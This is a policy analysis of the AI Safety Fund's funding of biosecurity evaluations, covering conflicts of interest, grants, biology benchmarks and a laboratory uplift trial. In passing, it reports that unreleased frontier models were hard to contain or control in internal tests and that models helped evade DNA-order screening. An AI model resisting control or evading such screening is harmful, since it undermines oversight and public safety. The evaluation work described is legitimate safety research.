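In its 2024 return, the Forum described a conflict-of-interest policy under which board members sign a statement each year that they have read the policy and will comply with it, and some must disclose financial interests and family relations. Unlike Meridian Prime, the Forum did not mention abstaining from votes. A strict abstention rule would also be difficult to apply to the most important findings, because all six directors work for companies that tougher regulation would affect, so all six would have to abstain.

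The Frontier Model Forum's current fund page does not mention an advisory committee or a conflict-of-interest policy for grants. It also has no equivalent of the promise that criticizing the donors would not rule out an award. The committee and the old policy may still apply, but a researcher considering approaching the Forum could not tell from that page.

At the four points where a funder can influence research, the two periods compare as follows:

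| Point of influence | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Meridian issued the calls, with advice from a committee that included company experts | The Forum plans narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks; no new call through July 2026 |
| Choice of grantees | By invitation in the first round; open call with eight criteria in the second | The Forum awarded the second round; reviewers unknown |
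| Conduct of the work | Researchers proposed their own methods and safety protocols; contract terms unknown | No announced change; contract terms unknown |
| Publication | Results to appear on the fund's website; committee to advise on other ways of sharing them | One benchmark awaiting an information hazard review in December 2025; reviewer unknown |

The largest known change is in who sets the questions and chooses the grantees. There is too little evidence to tell whether anything about publication changed. An information hazard review, which checks whether a result could help someone do harm, is sensible for a large set of questions about dangerous bacteria. But it would matter who carries it out, because the companies have a common view to promote. In March 2025 the Forum published a brief, based on its members' preliminary thinking, on which details of biological safety tests companies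 should make public, show only to trusted experts, or keep private.

### Was a safeguard lost?

The Forum could argue that it had little choice. Its administrator was laying off staff, more than 100 proposals were waiting for a decision, and Meridian Prime would soon lose access to its own financial system. Moving most of the money within a month protected the money from a messy closure. The Forum also meets every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies, so its staff can tell which tests developers lack and would use. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, so a grantee's discovery could reach all of them quickly.

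The Forum may be easier to hold responsible if the fund avoids an awkward subject, now that it manages the fund directly. When Meridian ran the fund, the Forum could say that an outside body made the decisions and still take credit for the results. In June 2025, the Forum's *Latest from the FMF* presented two benchmarks from the Meridian period as work the Forum had supported.

These are good reasons for the Forum to step in, but they don't explain why it kept the fund. Meridian had promised to find new sponsors for the organisations it sponsored, and as Meridian Prime closed, it sent about $200,000 to EarthShare, another 501(c)(3) charity. The Forum could have held the money for a few months and then passed it to a university, a foundation or a charity like EarthShare. It has not said whether it or the donors considered this. The Forum also didn't need to control the fund for company experts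 to advise it, since they had already done so when Meridian ran it.

How much independence the fund lost through the change depends on how independent Meridian was. The companies were its partners as well as its donors, they had experts on the committee, and an administrator in financial trouble would not have wanted to lose a large client. The donors may therefore have had more influence over the grants than the formal arrangement suggested. Still, Meridian Prime's directors did not owe their seats to AI companies, and they would not have suffered if a study had led to stricter rules for the industry.

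The second point matters more. Competition among the six companies can still restrain any one of them on the Forum's board, since the other five directors would notice if one tried to protect its own model. But pooling doesn't protect against an interest that all six share. An outside administrator could have provided some protection, which the Forum removed by taking over the fund.

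## What the fund has paid for in biosecurity

The grants are the most direct evidence of what a pooled fund chooses to support. The fund has made only 23, in two rounds, and between four and six of those that can be identified concern biology. The Forum has published a total for each round and the titles of the second-round projects, but not the rejected proposals, so outsiders have to guess what the funded projects were chosen over.

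### The first round

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first round totaled $4 million and went to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. Meridian approached the recipients itself. They apparently still had to submit proposals for review, since the Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2024 that the fund had recently "solicited an initial round of proposals". Meridian had promised to name the recipients in July 2024, but the fund's next update on its grants came only in November.

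The round covered biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI models. The Forum's annual report describes two of the 12 projects, both in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Nemesys Insights, a company that assesses security risks, built a larger set of prompts about dangerous bacteria. Both teams finished in early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

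The fund therefore supported at least two biology projects in this round. These two are unlikely to be typical, because an organisation that picks two projects out of 12 for its annual report will pick ones that went well.

### What the second round asked for

For the second round Meridian issued open calls. The biosecurity call and its cybersecurity twin offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, and a third call, on AI agents and synthetic content, had a limit of $500,000. Meridian Prime suggested six biosecurity topics, four of them about measuring danger:

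- whether a model could help someone hide harmful work from the people who would normally notice it
- what becomes possible when a language model operates specialised biological software
- how useful a model is as a research assistant to someone with harmful aims
- what a model knows about the controls that keep dangerous pathogens out of the wrong hands

One of the remaining two topics was unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Meridian noted that users can typically recover the knowledge through clever prompting or further training, and it wanted methods that would withstand both. The other topic was how to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from people who would remove the safeguards.

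Findings on any of the four measurement questions would mostly apply to AI models in general. They would therefore affect all the donors at once, and pooling helps least in that situation. The open-weight topic is a partial exception, because a discouraging result would hurt developers that give their models away more than those that sell access.

Meridian attached suggested reading to five of the six topics, including papers by two of the donors, Anthropic and OpenAI. Applicants may well have taken these as examples of what the fund wanted. But the list also included a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that recommended risk assessments over evaluations for biological tools. The fund mostly wanted to fund evaluations, so the list did not simply reflect the donors' views.

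### What it left out

The call did not mention disease surveillance, protective equipment, or how well DNA suppliers screen their orders in practice. Meridian described its topics as examples and welcomed others, but each project had to concern frontier models, their applications or related tools, which excludes most of that work. This is a reasonable boundary for a fund set up to evaluate AI models. Other funders cover the rest. In its 2026 biosecurity *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving, the large American philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, asked for work on masks, air disinfection, DNA screening and government policy, and said it would also consider systems for spotting new pathogens early.

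It is harder to explain why the fund left out the companies themselves. None of its six topics covered whether developers keep their safety commitments, how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, or whose safeguards are weakest. The fund wanted technical research, and some of these are policy questions, but finding the weakest safeguards is a technical one. The fund could have asked for something like the organisation Coefficient Giving suggested, which would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get past frontier companies' safeguards, including their customer checks and access controls.

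Meridian wrote its call about a year and a half earlier, when there were fewer biological safeguards to test, and a researcher could have proposed such a study without an invitation. But applicants tend to propose what a funder asks for, and the list in this call would have led them to study the abilities of models rather than the behaviour of companies.

### The 11 awards

On 11 December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals across all the second-round subjects. The average grant was about $455,000 based on the round figure of $5 million, or about $473,000 based on the annual report's figure of just over $5.2 million.

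At best, one proposal in nine succeeded, which is competitive but not extraordinary. The British government's AI Security Institute chose 60 of more than 800 applications, or about one in 13, in the first round of its Alignment Project, which pools public, corporate and philanthropic money for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The institute has also published that OpenAI, one of its corporate donors, gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, roughly a fifth. So a pooled fund can disclose a company's share, and OpenAI has accepted such disclosure at least once.

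The fund received about nine proposals for every grant it made, which gave the selectors a lot of discretion. Because they probably had several good proposals to choose from, they could have favoured a certain kind of result without funding bad work. Finding out whether they did would require seeing the rejected proposals.

The table lists the awards that are certainly or probably about biology.

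| Round | Grantee | Project | Connection to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test | Certain |
| First | Nemesys Insights | Benchmark on dangerous bacteria | Certain |
| Second | California Institute of Technology | Detecting "protein mimetic" biological threats with AI | Clear from the title |
| Second | Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | Clear from the title |
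| Second | SecureBio | Testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Probable, since SecureBio specialises in biology |
| Second | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Probable, since FutureHouse builds AI for biological research |

If these six awards were of average size for their rounds, the fund has spent about $2.6 million on biosecurity, or $1.6 million without the two probable ones. That is 17% to 28% of all its grant money. The true figure could be higher, because some other first-round projects may also have been about biology.

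The remaining seven awards in the second round went mainly to cybersecurity and AI agents. Meridian had aimed to fund eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity combined, and said it might fund more if the proposals were good. Judging by their titles, only about seven of the 11 funded projects are in those two subjects, with four on biosecurity (listed in the table) and three on cybersecurity. The Forum had money left over, so either few of the proposals were good enough or it preferred to keep a reserve.

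Four of the six biological awards are for benchmarks or other evaluations, and Faculty AI's red-teaming also tests models. None of the 11 titles mentions unlearning or the protection of open-weight models, although these made up a third of the suggested biosecurity topics. The emphasis on testing is consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 statement that evaluations and red-teaming would be the fund's main focus. It also suits the donors, because they would otherwise have to design such tests themselves, and a benchmark yields no embarrassing results until someone runs it on a model and publishes the score.

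Faculty AI's project seems the most likely to embarrass a single company, because automated attacks on several models would show which one failed first. Caltech's project is the most unusual of the six because its title suggests a tool for detecting dangerous proteins, which would be closer to the DNA screening that the funding call left out than to a chatbot test.

It is too early to judge the second round by its results. The Forum awarded the grants in November 2025 and the projects could last up to a year, so some of them may have only just finished.

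### Nearly eleven months

Biosecurity applicants had to submit by 20 January 2025, and the Forum announced its choices nearly eleven months later. A team could therefore wait almost as long for the grant as it was then allowed to spend on the research. Meridian's closure explains part of the delay, but Meridian had already held the proposals for months before announcing the closure, and the Forum took about five more months after receiving most of the money in June.

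Coefficient Giving planned to be much faster than the fund in 2026. It asked applicants for no more than 500 words by 11 May, aimed to reply by the end of June, and expected to spend another one to two months investigating the selected projects. The timelines are not quite comparable, because the fund's applicants submitted full proposals at the start. Speed still matters in this field, because a January 2025 proposal to test the latest models would have needed a different set of models by the time the money arrived.

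The wait was also harder on applicants without other funding. An established organisation can start a project with other money until the grant arrives, but a university researcher who needs the grant to hire someone usually cannot. A slow fund therefore tends to favour groups that already have several sources of income, and in this field those sources include AI developers.

### Only released models

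Meridian Prime repeated its 2024 restriction to released models in the calls on cybersecurity and AI agents, but the biosecurity call also accepted projects on the applications of frontier models and on biological design tools, which are specialised models that can, for example, propose new proteins. A bad finding about one of these tools would often concern a university laboratory or a small company rather than a donor, though one donor, Google, also develops AI for protein science.

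The condition has become more limiting since 2024. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A researcher who can study only released models would therefore be studying models much less powerful than those two of the donors already have.

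Tests of public models cover most of the present danger of biological misuse, because outsiders cannot use an unreleased model unless someone steals or leaks it. But these tests cannot warn the public before a model is released. By the time researchers find a problem, people have already had access to the model, and the developer cannot take it back if its weights are open.

Some outsiders test models before release, but they work directly with the companies. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), two of SecureBio's leaders, report in *2025 in Review* that the organisation carried out pre-release assessments with frontier developers, apparently as paid work. These tests have the most immediate commercial consequences, but they involve only one company and one assessor, so a pooled fund has no influence on the conflict of interest.

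### The grantees' other customers

SecureBio has other dealings with the companies. Mueller and Donoughe write that it licenses its evaluations to several developers and has supplied them with training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics. The developers use this material to filter training data, and they used it directly in designing several frontier models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents accompanying major releases.

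A grantee with a commercial contract can bring back the conflict that pooling was meant to remove. Return to the example in which a finding against company A costs A 6 units and gives each of its three rivals 2, so that a pool with equal shares has a stake of 0. Suppose a research group receives $450,000 from the pool and $900,000 in licence fees from A, and that influence follows money. The combined stake of the group's payers is

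(450,000 × 0 + 900,000 × (−6)) ÷ 1,350,000 = −4.

That is two-thirds of what it would be if A paid for everything. If the group earned equal fees from all four companies, the stake would return to 0, although each company could still end its contract after an unwelcome result. SecureBio has several such customers, so it is closer to the second case, but it has not said how much each one pays.

Nemesys Insights, the other grantee from both rounds, has assessed a model for Amazon, which is a member of the Forum but not a listed donor to the fund. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Nemesys chose 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each response without seeing the others' marks. The paper says only that the scoring was blind, which may mean the experts also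 didn't know which model had written the response. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%.

The model answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited exercise that the model routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological danger.

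Amazon published these unflattering numbers, which is some evidence that a company's own assessor can deliver unwelcome findings. But Krishna and colleagues, who work at Amazon, write in their introduction that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, and the conclusion they later report from Nemesys is narrower than that. A reader who stopped at the introduction would miss that the model had answered dozens of questions it should have refused.

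Amazon published the paper in July 2025. In November the Forum, which has an Amazon executive on its board, awarded Nemesys a second grant, for a benchmark and uplift study that probably concerns industrial control systems. There is no sign that the assessment affected the award. Very few groups have both expertise in dangerous pathogens and experience testing AI models, so a fund that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might have struggled to find competent grantees. The fund could still ask grantees to disclose those ties alongside their results.

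Both organisations also have public customers. A consortium that includes Nemesys will help SecureBio develop biological evaluations for the European Commission over three years, and SecureBio will fit existing tests, including its virology benchmark, into the Commission's assessment framework. SecureBio also has an American government contract and a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving. This income probably protects its independence better than a one-year pooled grant could, because SecureBio would still have work if it lost the AI companies' goodwill. A test begun with the companies' money may also help a regulator judge their products, so how the fund chose and supervised its first grantees matters well beyond the fund.

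### A comparison the fund may not have paid for

SecureBio's second-round grant is for testing AI agents, models that use software tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The closest published work is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of three tasks in which an agent has to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join, write code for a robot that does the joining, and get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

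The researchers ran eight models ten times on each task and compared them with biologists who had programming experience and up to five hours per task. The experts averaged 0.33 out of 1 on the design task, 0.22 on the screening task and 0.20 on the robot task. Every model with a usable score beat the median expert. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the experts had to write code for every task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand. But they also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, where code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, after a human assistant reported errors to the model and it corrected them.

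The refusals are more relevant to pooling, because pooled money should be most credible for findings that directly compare safeguards at the fund's donors. The researchers had disguised the purpose of the screening task. Two of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused it every time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview seldom refused and had the highest score, 0.78. Google comes out worst of the three donors, although a model's refusals are only one layer of a company's protection.

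It isn't clear that any pooled money went into the benchmark. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and "additional collaborator organizations" that they do not identify. The AI Safety Fund could be one of the unnamed organizations. The second-round grant probably didn't pay for the original benchmark, since Anthropic was already reporting results on the benchmark's tasks in May 2025, six months before the award. The grant could have paid for later runs, which included models from 2026, or an earlier grant could have supported the design.

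If the fund contributed, this is the best example so far of its money producing a result that one donor would dislike. Otherwise, other funders paid for a comparison that the fund's call never requested. A sentence naming the collaborators would settle the question, and the fund could require one from its grantees.

The public grant list may also be incomplete. Mueller and Donoughe say SecureBio received "multiple grants" from the Forum, which they call the "Foundation Model Forum", for research on agents, operational security and follow-up work on earlier pilots. The Forum's second-round list includes only the award for research on agents. The others may have come from the Forum's own budget, since it also funds researchers directly, or from what was left in the AI Safety Fund. The source matters because the fund includes philanthropists' money, while the Forum's own budget comes from its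 members.

### The fund's size, and what remains

Coefficient Giving expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. The fund's estimated $1.6 million to $2.6 million for biology, spread over two rounds, is about 2% of that. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because only part of Coefficient Giving's money will go to AI and much of it will go to things like protective equipment and policy work. Even so, the fund is a minor source of biosecurity funding overall.

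The fund's small size weakens one of the objections to pooling, that a scientist who offends the pool has nobody else to ask for money. At least one much larger biosecurity funder invites studies of the companies' safeguards. The fund is also too small to do much to shift the field away from research that individual companies pay for. Its largest permitted biosecurity grant, $600,000 for a year, would cover a benchmark or a modest experiment, but a researcher who wanted to study the same question for several years would need another source of money.

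The Forum plans to spend the remaining money, at most about $2.35 million, on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. That would pay for about five more grants of the second round's average size. Small, specific commissions could avoid another ten-month wait, but developers and outsiders face different bottlenecks. A developer may need a harder set of questions because its models can already answer the old ones, while a regulator may need to know which developer's safeguards fail first.

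The Forum already has around 90 unsuccessful proposals from the second round that could help it identify the bottlenecks. The applicants chose their own questions, and Meridian had promised that criticizing the donors would not disqualify them.

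## The funded benchmarks of dangerous biological knowledge

The Frontier Model Forum credits the AI Safety Fund with two finished benchmarks, both by teams that Meridian itself had approached. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has public scores for named models from three of the fund's four company donors. Nemesys Insights has published results from its benchmark on dangerous bacteria for only one model, which it did not name.

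### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT has 322 questions with images, including original photographs and pictures taken through a microscope. The questions cover methods useful for both legitimate research and causing harm. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), PhD-level virologists wrote them around realistic scenarios to test the know-how needed in a virology laboratory.

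An undated SecureBio guide for contributors describes how SecureBio collected questions. The guide doesn't name VCT but matches it closely. SecureBio recruited people with at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research and paid them per question. It wanted problems that a trained biologist from a different field could not easily solve, even with a fairly serious literature search. Contributors could not use language models to draft their questions. Other specialists reviewed the drafts without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio kept only those of high enough quality.

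The researchers gave expert virologists questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. It also outscored 94% of the experts when compared with each one on questions within that expert's specialty.

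The experts' low average does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about virology. VCT uses SecureBio's multiple-response format, in which a model or person must select every correct answer from a list, so someone who finds three out of four gets no credit. The question writers also looked for unusually hard problems. And virologists in real laboratories can ask colleagues, so a lone expert is a rather weak standard. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $37,000 for a study of how experts do on VCT when they work together, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

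The table gives later scores from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Developer | Released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 48% |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | July 2025 | 38% |
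| o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | 37% |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | February 2025 | 28% |

The order near the top means little. With 322 questions, the standard error of a score of 44% is

√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 are therefore tied for practical purposes, and even Opus 4.5's lead of four points could be chance. Developers may also run the test in different ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety reports, uses the VCT results for o3 as a case study in how methods vary.

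Scores rose further in 2026. SecureBio reported that one model it tested before release scored higher on VCT than any other model it had tried. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, describes OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable in biology, with "mixed changes relative to earlier models" and no distinct jump.

Refusals make recent scores harder to interpret. On two of SecureBio's related tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, and SecureBio had to correct for this before comparing them with other models. Without a correction, a low score could mean either that a model knows little biology or that its safeguards stopped it from answering. The difference matters if someone gets around the safeguards, because a model that has the knowledge could then provide it.

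VCT has stayed informative for longer than most tests of its kind. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models scored almost perfectly on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, with VCT an exception. By August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, could still find a set of hard tasks that separated the models, but many benchmark tasks were no longer informative.

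### From the steps of an attack to 1,010 prompts

Nemesys and its partner, Frontier Design Group, started from the concern that total scores on existing benchmarks can hide a serious danger. A model that fails 75% of the questions might look fairly safe, even if the 25% it got right together gave fairly complete instructions for one task. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and adds two others. Existing tests mostly ignore differences between attackers, although a small extremist group needs much more basic help than a state programme does. They also leave out the parts of an attack that have little to do with biology, such as avoiding detection.

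The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework has five levels. It divides broad categories of activity into elements, elements into tasks, tasks into questions an attacker might have, and questions into prompts, which are the exact words a tester gives a model. Because every prompt belongs to a particular task, a developer can see where in the process its model would help an attacker most.

Ten biosecurity experts, whose backgrounds included the FBI, the White House science office and university microbiology, revised a draft of the upper levels. The revised version had 27 elements and nine categories, which ran from deciding to seek a weapon to escaping discovery. The experts then listed 117 tasks and judged how much AI could help with each.

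Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology wrote the attackers' questions. The non-experts were there to imitate less skilled attackers, who are more likely than states to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. At least three people worked on each task, or five if the experts thought AI could help with it a lot. They wrote 2,991 questions, and the researchers kept 1,361 after removing those that were unclear, duplicated, easy to answer without AI or about terrorism in general.

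In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) then collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from existing benchmarks, role-playing exercises and writers working online. After removing duplicates and weak prompts, they kept 1,010. Each of these had to be hard to answer with ordinary search tools, for example because a search might find nothing, take hours or return wrong information.

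That rule is the benchmark's main advantage over a knowledge quiz, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives an attacker little extra help. The benchmark still measures uplift indirectly. The researchers assume that a good answer to a hard-to-search question would help someone, but nobody tries to carry out a task using the answer.

### The pilot

Nemesys tested the benchmark on one open-source model, which it considered comparable to leading commercial ones. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 15 experts rate 942 answers. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 answers, scoring each from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. The experts also rated how novel the answers were and how readily a user would accept them.

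| Measure | Average | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger if made public | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | n/a | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Most answers were accurate but left out too much to be dangerous on their own. The model refused only 8.1% of the prompts. The researchers had set up the tests to keep refusals low, so this is not its refusal rate in ordinary use, but they would still have expected a safe model to refuse most of the prompts. They concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk and graded it B+ overall by a cautious standard and A- by a more tolerant one.

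The percentages are more trustworthy than the grades. The cautious grade averages three others, based on the share of answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete (47.6%), the share that were dangerous, accurate and complete (10.0%), and the share with a high combined risk score (10.1%). As labelled, the paper's conversion table turns these into F, B and B, which average to a C. Ackerman and colleagues gave C, A and A, which average to the B+. They either used the column meant for tolerant readers or mislabelled it.

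The same calculation has another inconsistency. The overall figure is 47.6%, but the figure for each of the nine categories is at least 75.9%, which is impossible if the overall figure is right. The category figures are close to those for accuracy alone, so they probably count answers that pass on any single measure.

The formula for the combined risk score also seems to contain a misprint. Leaving out the adjustments for novelty, acceptance and refusals, it is

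(danger × 5) × (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2).

With the average ratings from the pilot, this comes to about 298, although the lower threshold for concern is 55. Adding the two parts instead gives about 34.5, close to the reported average of 32.8, so the researchers presumably added them. These mistakes can be fixed, and they don't show that the model was dangerous. But the paper suggests that a developer could use the overall grade to decide whether to release a model, and the difference between a B+ and a C would then matter a lot.

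In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) call the framework an important step but criticise it for concentrating on tasks. They say it has no explicit scale for how far an answer escalates towards usable help, and does not treat misuse as a process with a life cycle. They propose their own scheme to fill these gaps. The life-cycle criticism seems overstated, since the framework's nine categories cover an attack from the first decision onwards. The escalation criticism is fairer, because the danger scale measures how harmful an answer would be but not whether the model has moved from general explanation to planning the work.

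Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that their bacterial benchmark tests a language model without specialised biological tools and largely leaves out its use as an agent. Provatas and colleagues tested a biomedical model by itself and then inside an agent that could search and plan. Its score on an existing test of hazardous biology and chemistry rose from 74.6% to 78.5%. In a separate comparison, two biological agents gave structured help with requests that ordinary chatbots mostly refused. A developer that ran the bacterial benchmark only on the model by itself could therefore underestimate what customers can do with the model.

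### Who paid, and who holds the questions

The first and third papers on the bacterial benchmark contain no funding or competing-interest statements, and they do not name the fund or any of its donors as a source of money. The first cites the Forum, but only for its definition of a benchmark. Someone who read these two papers without seeing the Forum's website would not know that AI developers had helped pay for the work.

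A statement of competing interests would have been the obvious place to mention Nemesys's work for Amazon. Instead, Ackerman and colleagues refer to earlier experiments that they cannot attribute or describe, partly because of non-disclosure agreements. These agreements may have been with an AI company or a government agency. They may well be justified, but they prevent readers from judging the researchers' other ties.

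VCT had more than one source of support. The Forum credits the fund with supporting it, Open Philanthropy paid for the study of expert teams, and SecureBio told its question writers that the money came from "donations and partnerships". SecureBio also told them that it did not intend to make money from the results and would keep the underlying data away from AI developers. The intended audience was mainly governments and independent organisations that monitor AI.

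Developers now use VCT too. According to Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeoverBench, major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. VCT may also be among the evaluations that SecureBio licenses to developers, though Mueller and Donoughe do not say so. The practical reason for sharing it is that a developer can't easily test an unreleased model without the questions. But a company that has the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a higher score reflected greater skill in virology.

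According to the Frontier Model Forum, regulators and academic researchers can get VCT as well as the companies. SecureBio had reserved the right to set conditions on access. There is no evidence that a donor can stop SecureBio from giving the questions to someone else, but the Forum, which is the companies' own trade association, helps distribute them.

Access to the bacterial benchmark is tighter. After an information hazard review, the team removed details of four of the nine categories from the public paper and offered the full outline to people with an established record in AI safety. Ackerman and colleagues do not say who carried out the review. The team restricts the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because the list could serve as a blueprint for an attack. The papers carry the copyright of Nemesys and Frontier Design Group, which is weak evidence that the grantees, rather than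 the fund, own the benchmark.

### Did the results embarrass the donors?

The companies had some reason to dislike VCT's finding, because it could encourage stricter rules for all of them. Pooling their money does not remove their shared interest in avoiding such rules, so SecureBio's publication of the finding is modestly encouraging evidence about how the fund treated its grantees. Mueller and Donoughe report that VCT came up throughout a House committee hearing on AI and biology.

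The finding was also flattering, because a company that sells AI to drug researchers can use the same score as evidence that its product is good at science. VCT measures what a model knows rather than how responsibly its developer behaves, and the developer with the top score can present itself as both technically ahead and frank about the dangers.

The companies' later behaviour suggests that they wanted the tool. OpenAI reported VCT results for o3, and Anthropic used the test for Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which also cite SecureBio's tests, may have used it too. In its later biosecurity call, the AI Safety Fund asked for "robust evaluation frameworks for bio-related capabilities", similar to what it had already funded. Nemesys designed its prompts so that developers could put them directly into a model and suggested, among other uses, a go/no-go rule for releases.

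Developers also have less to fear from a test when nobody has agreed what score is too high. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A developer can therefore report that its model beats most virologists on a test and still decide for itself what, if anything, to do about it.

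The bacterial benchmark gave the donors even less to worry about, because its published results don't identify a company and its overall conclusion was reassuring. Nemesys withheld the model's name because the model refused so little that naming it might attract people who wanted to misuse it. That is a good reason, but withholding the name also means that no developer has had to answer for the result.

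SecureBio has published more awkward findings outside these two projects. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, an early version rarely refused to help evade the checks on DNA orders once OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, as SecureBio reported in December 2026. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio did this work directly with OpenAI, so a pool was evidently not necessary for an unwelcome result to reach the public, although OpenAI had fixed the problem by then.

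SecureBio also regularly publishes BioTIER results for models from ten developers. BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts that measures whether models refuse hazardous requests and still answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November. BioTIER compares companies' safeguards directly, but the Forum has not named it as one of the fund's projects.

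The fund can more plausibly take credit for helping to create a common test, which rivals might not have accepted from a single company. But developers also keep adding their own tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two new ones that OpenAI built internally, including one based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Using unpublished results makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training, but it also prevents OpenAI's rivals and critics from running the same test.

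## The laboratory trial funded by the Forum and Sentinel Bio

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested people in a laboratory, which neither of the fund's two benchmarks did. It was the largest randomised trial of its kind to date. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

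The AI Safety Fund may not have paid for any of the trial. In a 2025 update, the Frontier Model Forum credited the fund with the two benchmarks, then wrote under a separate heading that the Forum was funding the trial together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. It did not say that any of the trial's money came from the fund. It gave the fund's email address for questions about the whole update, so the same staff may have handled the benchmarks and the trial, but that is weak evidence about who paid for the trial. Hong and colleagues list a third funder, the Packard Foundation, which is one of the fund's philanthropic partners.

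The trial is still a useful case because the Forum gets its revenue from members' fees, so its share was probably pooled company money too. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial put its cost at $1.9 million, more than three times the largest biosecurity grant in the fund's open call. None of the funders has said how much it paid.

### How the trial worked

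Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Everyone took a four-hour introduction to AI models before being assigned to a group, so that the two groups would start with similar skills.

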